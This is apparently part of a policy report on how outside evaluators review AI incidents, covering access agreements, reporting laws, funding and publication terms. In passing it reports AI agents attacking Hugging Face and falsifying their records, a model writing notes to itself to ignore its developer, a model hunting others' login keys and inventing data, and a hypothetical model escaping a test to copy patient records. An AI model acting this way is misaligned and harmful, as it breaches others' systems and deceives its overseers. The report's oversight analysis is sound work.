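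| Engagement | Questions | Access | Payment | Redaction right and veto | Staff approval, appeals and disclosure of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's test incidents | The four incidents | Transcripts, including from other dates; staff may share confidential information | None, under METR's funding rules | — | — |
| METR's first review of Anthropic's August risk report | One section, on misalignment | The internal report only | None, under METR's funding rules | Any part; veto held but not used | METR disclosed the terms |
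| METR on AI research at Anthropic | How much AI speeds it up | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | None; free use of models | Any non-public information | METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether findings depended on them |
| METR's employee-like access to Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team | None | Narrow categories; no veto | METR can publicly dispute redactions |
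| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert safeguards | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | — | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Apollo can explain its conditions and limits |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run; later, monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | None, under METR's funding rules | Confidential information | — |
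| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | — | Confidential information | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI approves staff; appeals go to executives and a board committee; Transluce can disclose terms |

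METR is the reviewer in five of the eight rows. That reflects its expertise, but it also means that a disagreement between METR and either company would remove a large share of the outside scrutiny of that company.

### The models Transluce can't write about

Transluce has published its terms in unusual detail. It has editorial control over its report, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses internally and has not released, even though it will have access to at least one.

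This restriction is much broader than a redaction. If OpenAI had imposed it on METR in August, METR could have published almost nothing, because about 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. One of Anthropic's four incidents also involved an unreleased model. Unreleased models are often a company's most capable, and they may run without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Protecting trade secrets can justify removing details of how a company built such a model, but it's hard to see how it justifies hiding whether the model deceives people.

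Transluce will give its complete findings, including those the public can't read, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after trying OpenAI's executives. That is better than having nobody to appeal to, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review and oversaw OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack.

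Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair reasons to reject someone, but a company could also use them to keep out a researcher it finds difficult, so it would help if Transluce reported any rejections.

Transluce can ask for more material during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Refusing therefore has consequences for OpenAI, because outsiders will hear about it, which they don't in an ordinary commissioned review. This publication clause is probably the easiest part of these agreements to copy.

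### AEF-1 and the evaluators' own rules

Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Readers of commissioned assessments have usually had to piece the terms together from footnotes and press statements, if the terms were public at all. If every evaluator reported its conditions in the same form, readers could quickly see which evaluators had worked freely and which had worked under a veto.

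Even under a reporting standard, an evaluator can accurately disclose bad terms and still have to work under them, and a company can look for an evaluator that accepts them. METR has carefully disclosed its terms for months, but still could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic's research.

Evaluators also set their own rules. METR refuses company money, and Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result. Companies have started setting conditions too. Anthropic rules out equity and expects evaluators not to depend financially or operationally on the company they assess.

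The last condition is the hardest to meet. METR used free tokens from Anthropic to analyse Anthropic's data, in an Anthropic office, with access that Anthropic can withdraw. Judging by what METR published, this arrangement did not produce a favourable report. Still, embedding an evaluator lets it see more but makes it more dependent on the company, and the evaluator's own policies cannot change that.

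### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Embedded reviewers learn a lot from talking to employees. OpenAI may have made its employees less willing to talk when it dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside organisation. The three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

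One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. This does not show that OpenAI fired Korbak for helping the evaluators. A company is entitled to stop employees from passing secrets to outsiders without permission, and the researchers' worries about embedded evaluators don't refute the allegation.

The effect on other employees may not depend on who was right. An OpenAI employee thinking of telling an evaluator about an ignored warning now knows that a colleague whose role was to work with evaluators lost his job over confidential information. Saying nothing is the safest choice unless the rules on what employees may share are very clear.

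OpenAI's agreement with Apollo sets cautious rules for talking to employees. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an unapproved employee can't raise a concern privately. Under another condition, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

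The second rule is defensible, since employees can be mistaken and a careful investigator would want corroboration anyway. But some valuable evidence can't be corroborated, such as the second-hand "we dodged a bullet" remark in Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise. Under OpenAI's rule, Apollo could have published such a remark only with the company's confirmation or separate proof.

Anthropic's agreement on its test incidents is better on this point, because it expressly permits employees to share confidential information with METR. A promise not to punish them for doing so would make it stronger. Protection from punishment matters most in an incident review, where the central question is often who knew what and when. OpenAI has not said who saw the warnings in May and June, and those people would have the most to fear from an interview.

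### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics say it did not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

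OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

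Both sides can be right about the facts. Testing checkpoints from a company's largest training run is deep access by any earlier measure, but it is not the access an employee has, as Transluce says of its own pilot. The lack of a standard is a fair reason to start small, but there was no standard in September either, when Altman made the promise.

The lack of access to Slack messages would be unusual in other kinds of commissioned review. Companies have routinely let law firms read employees' internal messages, partly because lawyers must keep them confidential. Covington read such messages at Microsoft, and Quinn Emanuel did at Cruise. An evaluator that intends to publish poses a bigger risk to the company, but OpenAI could manage that risk with the redaction right it already has.

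Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to start them, but he insisted that they fall short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is plausible, and that it did not mention what Altman had said. The Accord asks companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is much easier to fulfill than a promise of employee-like access.

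## Who should commission, fund and act on reviews of AI incidents?

If OpenAI had refused to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, no American AI law would have obliged it to admit anyone else.

### What the law requires after an incident

Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits that Illinois requires start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws share nearly identical definitions (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard.

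The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It lists four kinds of incident, and the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit any of them well.

| Critical safety incident under the Illinois law | Does the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury | No |
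| A catastrophic risk comes true, such as a cyberattack without human oversight that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

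The last category might apply because some agents falsified their own records, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool people, and OpenAI could dispute that catastrophic risk had materially increased. A company lawyer could therefore defend not reporting the attack to the state, even though it involved about 700 agents.

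California's law was already in force in July, but the public can't find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, according to the copy on the legal site Counsel Stack.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In California and Illinois, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the state can be very brief. Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Officials must review each report, but the public regularly gets only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and by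 January 2029 in Illinois.

These deadlines would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI told the public a day after finding evidence that its agents were responsible. They would have been more useful for the German wiki incident, which OpenAI kept quiet about, but posts on a wiki don't seem to fit any of the four categories.

The European Union has a similar gap. Developers can sign a code of practice that accompanies its AI Act, and OpenAI has done so. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki filled by AI agents is not clearly either.

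### Who has to admit an investigator?

A company that reports an incident gives the state its own version of events. Outsiders can check that version properly only if the company has to give them access, and few of these rules require that.

| Law | Duty to report | Duty to admit an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Within 15 days | No audit requirement, and none in the section on incidents |
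| New York RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | No audit requirement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Within 72 hours | A yearly auditor from 2028, whom the company picks |
| EU AI Act and code | Deadlines for security breaches and serious harm | The European Commission can evaluate models, with the help of outside experts |

The Illinois auditor checks whether a large developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risk. The audit isn't an incident investigation, but the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could ask whether staff followed the plan after a break-in.

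The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These are good rules, but the auditor can still hope to be rehired next year, which is the incentive that matters in the model of reviewer bias above. The company must publish the report within 30 days and justify any redactions. It sends the state the same redacted copy, so officials will struggle to judge whether the redactions were necessary.

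The EU's powers go much further. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it would use them. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) explains that the Commission could demand a model's weights, inspect the systems that run it, and get every level of access that the company's employees have. It could also make the company switch off any logging that would let the company watch the evaluation. Six months after the draft was published, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which the draft would have given the Commission's evaluators as a legal right.

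Uuk, who works for the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, mostly supported the draft but found several gaps. The Commission would only have to take experts' independence "into account", and the experts would not have to declare conflicts of interest. The Commission would also not have to publish the experts' findings.

The Commission may soon use its powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption exempts the companies' tests. If they are right, the strongest power in the table would not cover the best-known incidents so far, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four break-ins, because they all happened during tests.

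### What should trigger a review?

One advantage of letting companies decide when to hold a review is that they see the trouble first, and nobody else can order a review of an incident they have never heard of. But outsiders can also find incidents that a company has not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki incident when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a German software developers' wiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

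Less than two weeks later, on 16 September, OpenAI announced a voluntary procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how the procedure works. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will report a case publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

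OpenAI published accounts of six incidents with the framework. In one, an unreleased model kept summaries for itself and wrote instructions in them to ignore its developer's messages. In another, a model searched public code for other people's login keys, then invented earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. Most of the six probably wouldn't count as critical safety incidents under the state laws, so OpenAI's voluntary procedure covers cases outside those laws.

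The slowest track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. This is partly justified, because a company whose systems are still vulnerable may need time to fix them before attackers read about the flaw. But these cases have also affected people outside OpenAI. OpenAI says it may issue an early notice, and it would be better to promise one.

The disclosure period also can't start until somebody notices the behaviour. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, but OpenAI says it observed all of them in the six months before it published. If both dates are right, the earliest incident went unnoticed for more than four months. The framework also covers only disclosure and doesn't provide for an outside reviewer, however serious the case.

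An industry scheme could set the same trigger for reviews at every company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes regular audits of AI developers, with extra reviews after serious incidents. A shared scheme would stop each company from choosing its own definition of "serious", but the companies would all benefit from agreeing on a high threshold.

Legislators have no such interest, but the state laws show that they can also set the threshold too high. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that "could have caused harm". That is sensible for reporting, but using the same definition to trigger full investigations would produce far too many. A narrower rule would require a review whenever a model enters or changes someone else's system without permission. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident,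 Anthropic's four break-ins and probably the wiki incident, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate catastrophic risk.

### Who should pick the reviewer?

A company can move quickly if it picks the reviewer itself. OpenAI and METR reached an agreement eight days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. A government tender could hardly be that fast. But the Gujarat experiment suggests that reviewers are less honest when they depend on the company to choose them.

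Under an industry scheme, companies could use a list of accredited reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, which could revoke accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

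The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain from a rule that made companies hire evaluators. Somebody else should therefore decide who gets accredited, though the conflict of interest isn't a reason to reject the idea. Very few evaluators would be accredited at first, so accreditation would do little to reduce the dependence on METR.

A public body could appoint reviewers without asking the company. Developers would find it harder to influence, but governments might not, as the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board showed. It might also lack the expertise to tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

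For now, the best arrangement is probably for a company to agree on a list of several reviewers before an incident, and for an outside panel to choose from it after one. The company could still object on security grounds, but it would be agreeing to the list before it knew what the reviewer might find.

### Who should pay?

Reviewers hired by the company whose model did the damage may go easy on it to win their next contract, though it seems fair that the company should pay for finding out what went wrong. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

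They propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million when they wrote. The nonprofit would rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference.

The contributions look sufficient. METR valued its free use of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face review at about $400,000, so the smallest contribution would cover model use for 25 such reviews, though not the investigators' salaries. Three contributions at the top of the range would exceed the annual budget of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

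A voluntary fund would be easy to undermine. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start it, and a company that disliked a report could stop contributing. Reviewers would still depend on companies for access.

A legislature could stop companies from withdrawing their money by turning the contribution into a compulsory levy. Ordinary tax funding would be even more independent of the industry, but politicians can cut it, and taxpayers would pay for the mistakes of very rich companies. The levy is the better choice. Until one exists, a company can at least pay the full fee to a third party before the reviewer starts work.

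### Who should set the scope?

The company knows what evidence exists and can keep a review manageable. At OpenAI, this led to a review that left out how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI has since become more open about this question, at least in writing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a document that OpenAI published on 22 September. In it, the company invites assessors to examine its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. The questions for assessors include whether training rewards deception, cheating or getting around restrictions, which METR wanted to know in August. But the document sets general priorities for assessments and doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can ask this question after an incident.

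An industry scheme could set a minimum scope for reviews and show readers how far to trust the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose.

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Can anyone do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the best current practice |
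| AAL-2 | A view of the whole company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet |

A label like this would have helped readers of Microsoft's statement in May 2025 that there was no evidence of harm in Gaza. But one label for a whole report can mislead. METR, for example, had strong evidence about the main message board but had to take OpenAI's word for the start date. Grading each important finding separately would be more useful.

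Evaluators also need a common way to describe their access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels. At AL1, the lowest, evaluators can question a model and read its answers, but learn little about how the company built it. At AL2, they also see part of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the EU code, which requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

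The levels are designed for testing models before release, when time is often short. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The levels don't suit incidents very well. METR couldn't question the main model in the Hugging Face attack at all, which is less access than AL1, but it read that model's raw reasoning in more than a thousand transcripts. A scale for incidents would also need to cover access to logs, internal messages and interviews with staff.

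Unlike most commissioned reviewers, a public investigator can widen the scope of a review as evidence comes in. But an investigator with no limits could spend two years on a question that needed an answer in two months. A sensible compromise is to set a few compulsory questions in advance, including what caused the incident and whether warnings were missed, and let the reviewer add others if they explain why.

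### Who should read the full report?

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to directors and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary or a redacted copy, and would have to accept the reviewer's judgment.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, thinks that asking auditors to verify companies' claims about losing control of AI is the wrong priority at the moment. In a personal post, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra thinks outside investigators should behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

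Cotra gives three reasons. Developers mostly learn about one another's safety work from public information, since sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who don't profit from faster development, could join the debate. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

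The main objection is that the same details can help competitors build more powerful models. Anthropic made this argument when it refused to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted version of METR's study of the company's research. The objection is reasonable for a study of how fast a company is improving its models, but much weaker for an incident review, which mostly covers what a model did and who noticed.

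Cotra writes that a careful reader's interpretation is "about as good as mine". This may also be too generous to METR's own report, because OpenAI kept most of the extracts from the agents' reasoning out of it. Still, other developers could learn much more from the extracts that METR did publish than they would have from a private verdict that the incident was "serious".

A good arrangement would publish the evidence and also give a regulator the full report. Companies can fairly ask for time to fix a security flaw first, as OpenAI does in its September document, but the reviewer should set the final publication date.

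### Who can make a company respond?

A company accountable only to itself can act the same day, and often does, but it can also assess its own progress, as Meta did. An industry scheme could withdraw a company's certificate, or insurers could charge the company more. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments refuse to buy from developers that haven't been audited. These penalties would work better on a small developer that needs customers than on a company with a billion users.

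Only a public body can force an unwilling company to answer. One option is an AI incident investigation board with powers like those of the transport safety board. Companies would have to reply to its recommendations in writing, but it would have no authority over which models they release.

The objections to the board are mostly practical. The board would compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and it might work as slowly as the transport board does. It could address both problems by hiring outside evaluators for particular cases and publishing the basic facts within weeks. It would also need protection from a government that wanted to dismiss its members, which the law can only partly provide.

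No proposal before Congress would quite create a duty to admit an investigator. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to such a duty because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

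A regulator that had approved a model would be an awkward choice to investigate it after an incident, which is a good reason to keep investigators separate from the regulator, whichever bill succeeds. A federal law could also change what states require. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will let designated federal rules on incident reports and audits replace its own if the federal rules are at least equivalent.

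### Terms for a hypothetical incident

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an unreleased model at an imaginary developer, Larch, escapes from a coding test and copies patient records from a chain of dental clinics. Larch traces the intrusion to its model on 8 March. An engineer had reported strange network traffic in January, but nobody followed up. No patient is physically harmed, so Larch might not have to report the incident under the Illinois law.

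The terms below would give a reviewer a fair chance of finding out what happened. "Alone" means that Larch could adopt the clause without a new law.

| Clause | Real case behind it | Alone, or by law? |
|---|---|---|
| **Start.** The review begins by 18 March. The clinics can also demand one. | OpenAI disclosed the wiki incident only after outsiders had | Alone for Larch's promise; law to give every victim this right |
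| **Evidence.** Larch keeps all its logs and a secure copy of the model that the reviewer can run. | METR couldn't run the main Hugging Face attacker; Microsoft lacked the logs to trace its stolen key | Alone |
| **Reviewer.** An outside panel picks from a list agreed before the incident. | Plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors, who often filed false readings | Alone, once a panel exists; law to make it compulsory |
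| **Fee.** Larch pays a third party in full before work starts, and gives the reviewer no other work for two years. | Facebook hired BSR again after the Myanmar assessment | Alone |
| **Scope.** The review covers training, safeguards, the January warning and Larch's response. The reviewer can add questions and earlier dates. | OpenAI kept its training, safeguards and response out of METR's scope | Alone |
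| **Completeness.** The reviewer samples Larch's records at random and publishes how much of the activity the evidence covers. | OpenAI's first transcripts covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity | Alone |
| **Staff.** The reviewer can read internal messages and interview anyone privately. Larch punishes nobody for answering. | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with unapproved staff | Alone for the promise; law for protection that staff can enforce |
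| **Written facts.** The reviewer writes down the facts and recommendations, and keeps them separate from legal advice. | WilmerHale reportedly wrote no report on Altman's dismissal | Alone |
| **Publication.** The report appears by 30 June. Larch can remove only patient data, unfixed security flaws and specific trade secrets, and the reviewer marks each gap. | Meta published four pages on India; Transluce can't publish results on unreleased models | Alone |
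| **Regulator.** A public body gets the full report, and Larch keeps its legal privilege against everyone else. | Capital One's disclosure to four regulators counted against it in court | Law |
| **Reply.** Larch answers each recommendation within 90 days. The reviewer returns after a year to measure the results. | Meta counted its own completed recommendations and gave no error rates | Alone; law for penalties |
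| **Refusal.** If Larch withholds evidence, a public investigator can demand it. | Facebook didn't give the UN mission its hate speech figures for Myanmar | Law |

Larch could adopt most of the measures in this table now, but its lawyers would object. The clinics' patients will probably sue, and a public report about an ignored warning would greatly help their case. Rivals that publish nothing would avoid this risk. Larch might get some credit from prosecutors, as Cruise did, but that is much less certain than the lawsuit. Developers are therefore more likely to adopt these measures voluntarily if several commit together.

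The staff clause is another case where a promise may not be enough. The Illinois law defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who noticed the strange traffic might not qualify, and would then have to rely on Larch's word when deciding whether to talk to the reviewer.

If Larch adopts only one clause before its first incident, it should adopt the one on evidence, because it can't recover logs it has already deleted. It can still negotiate the reviewer, the scope and the redactions in the weeks after an attack.
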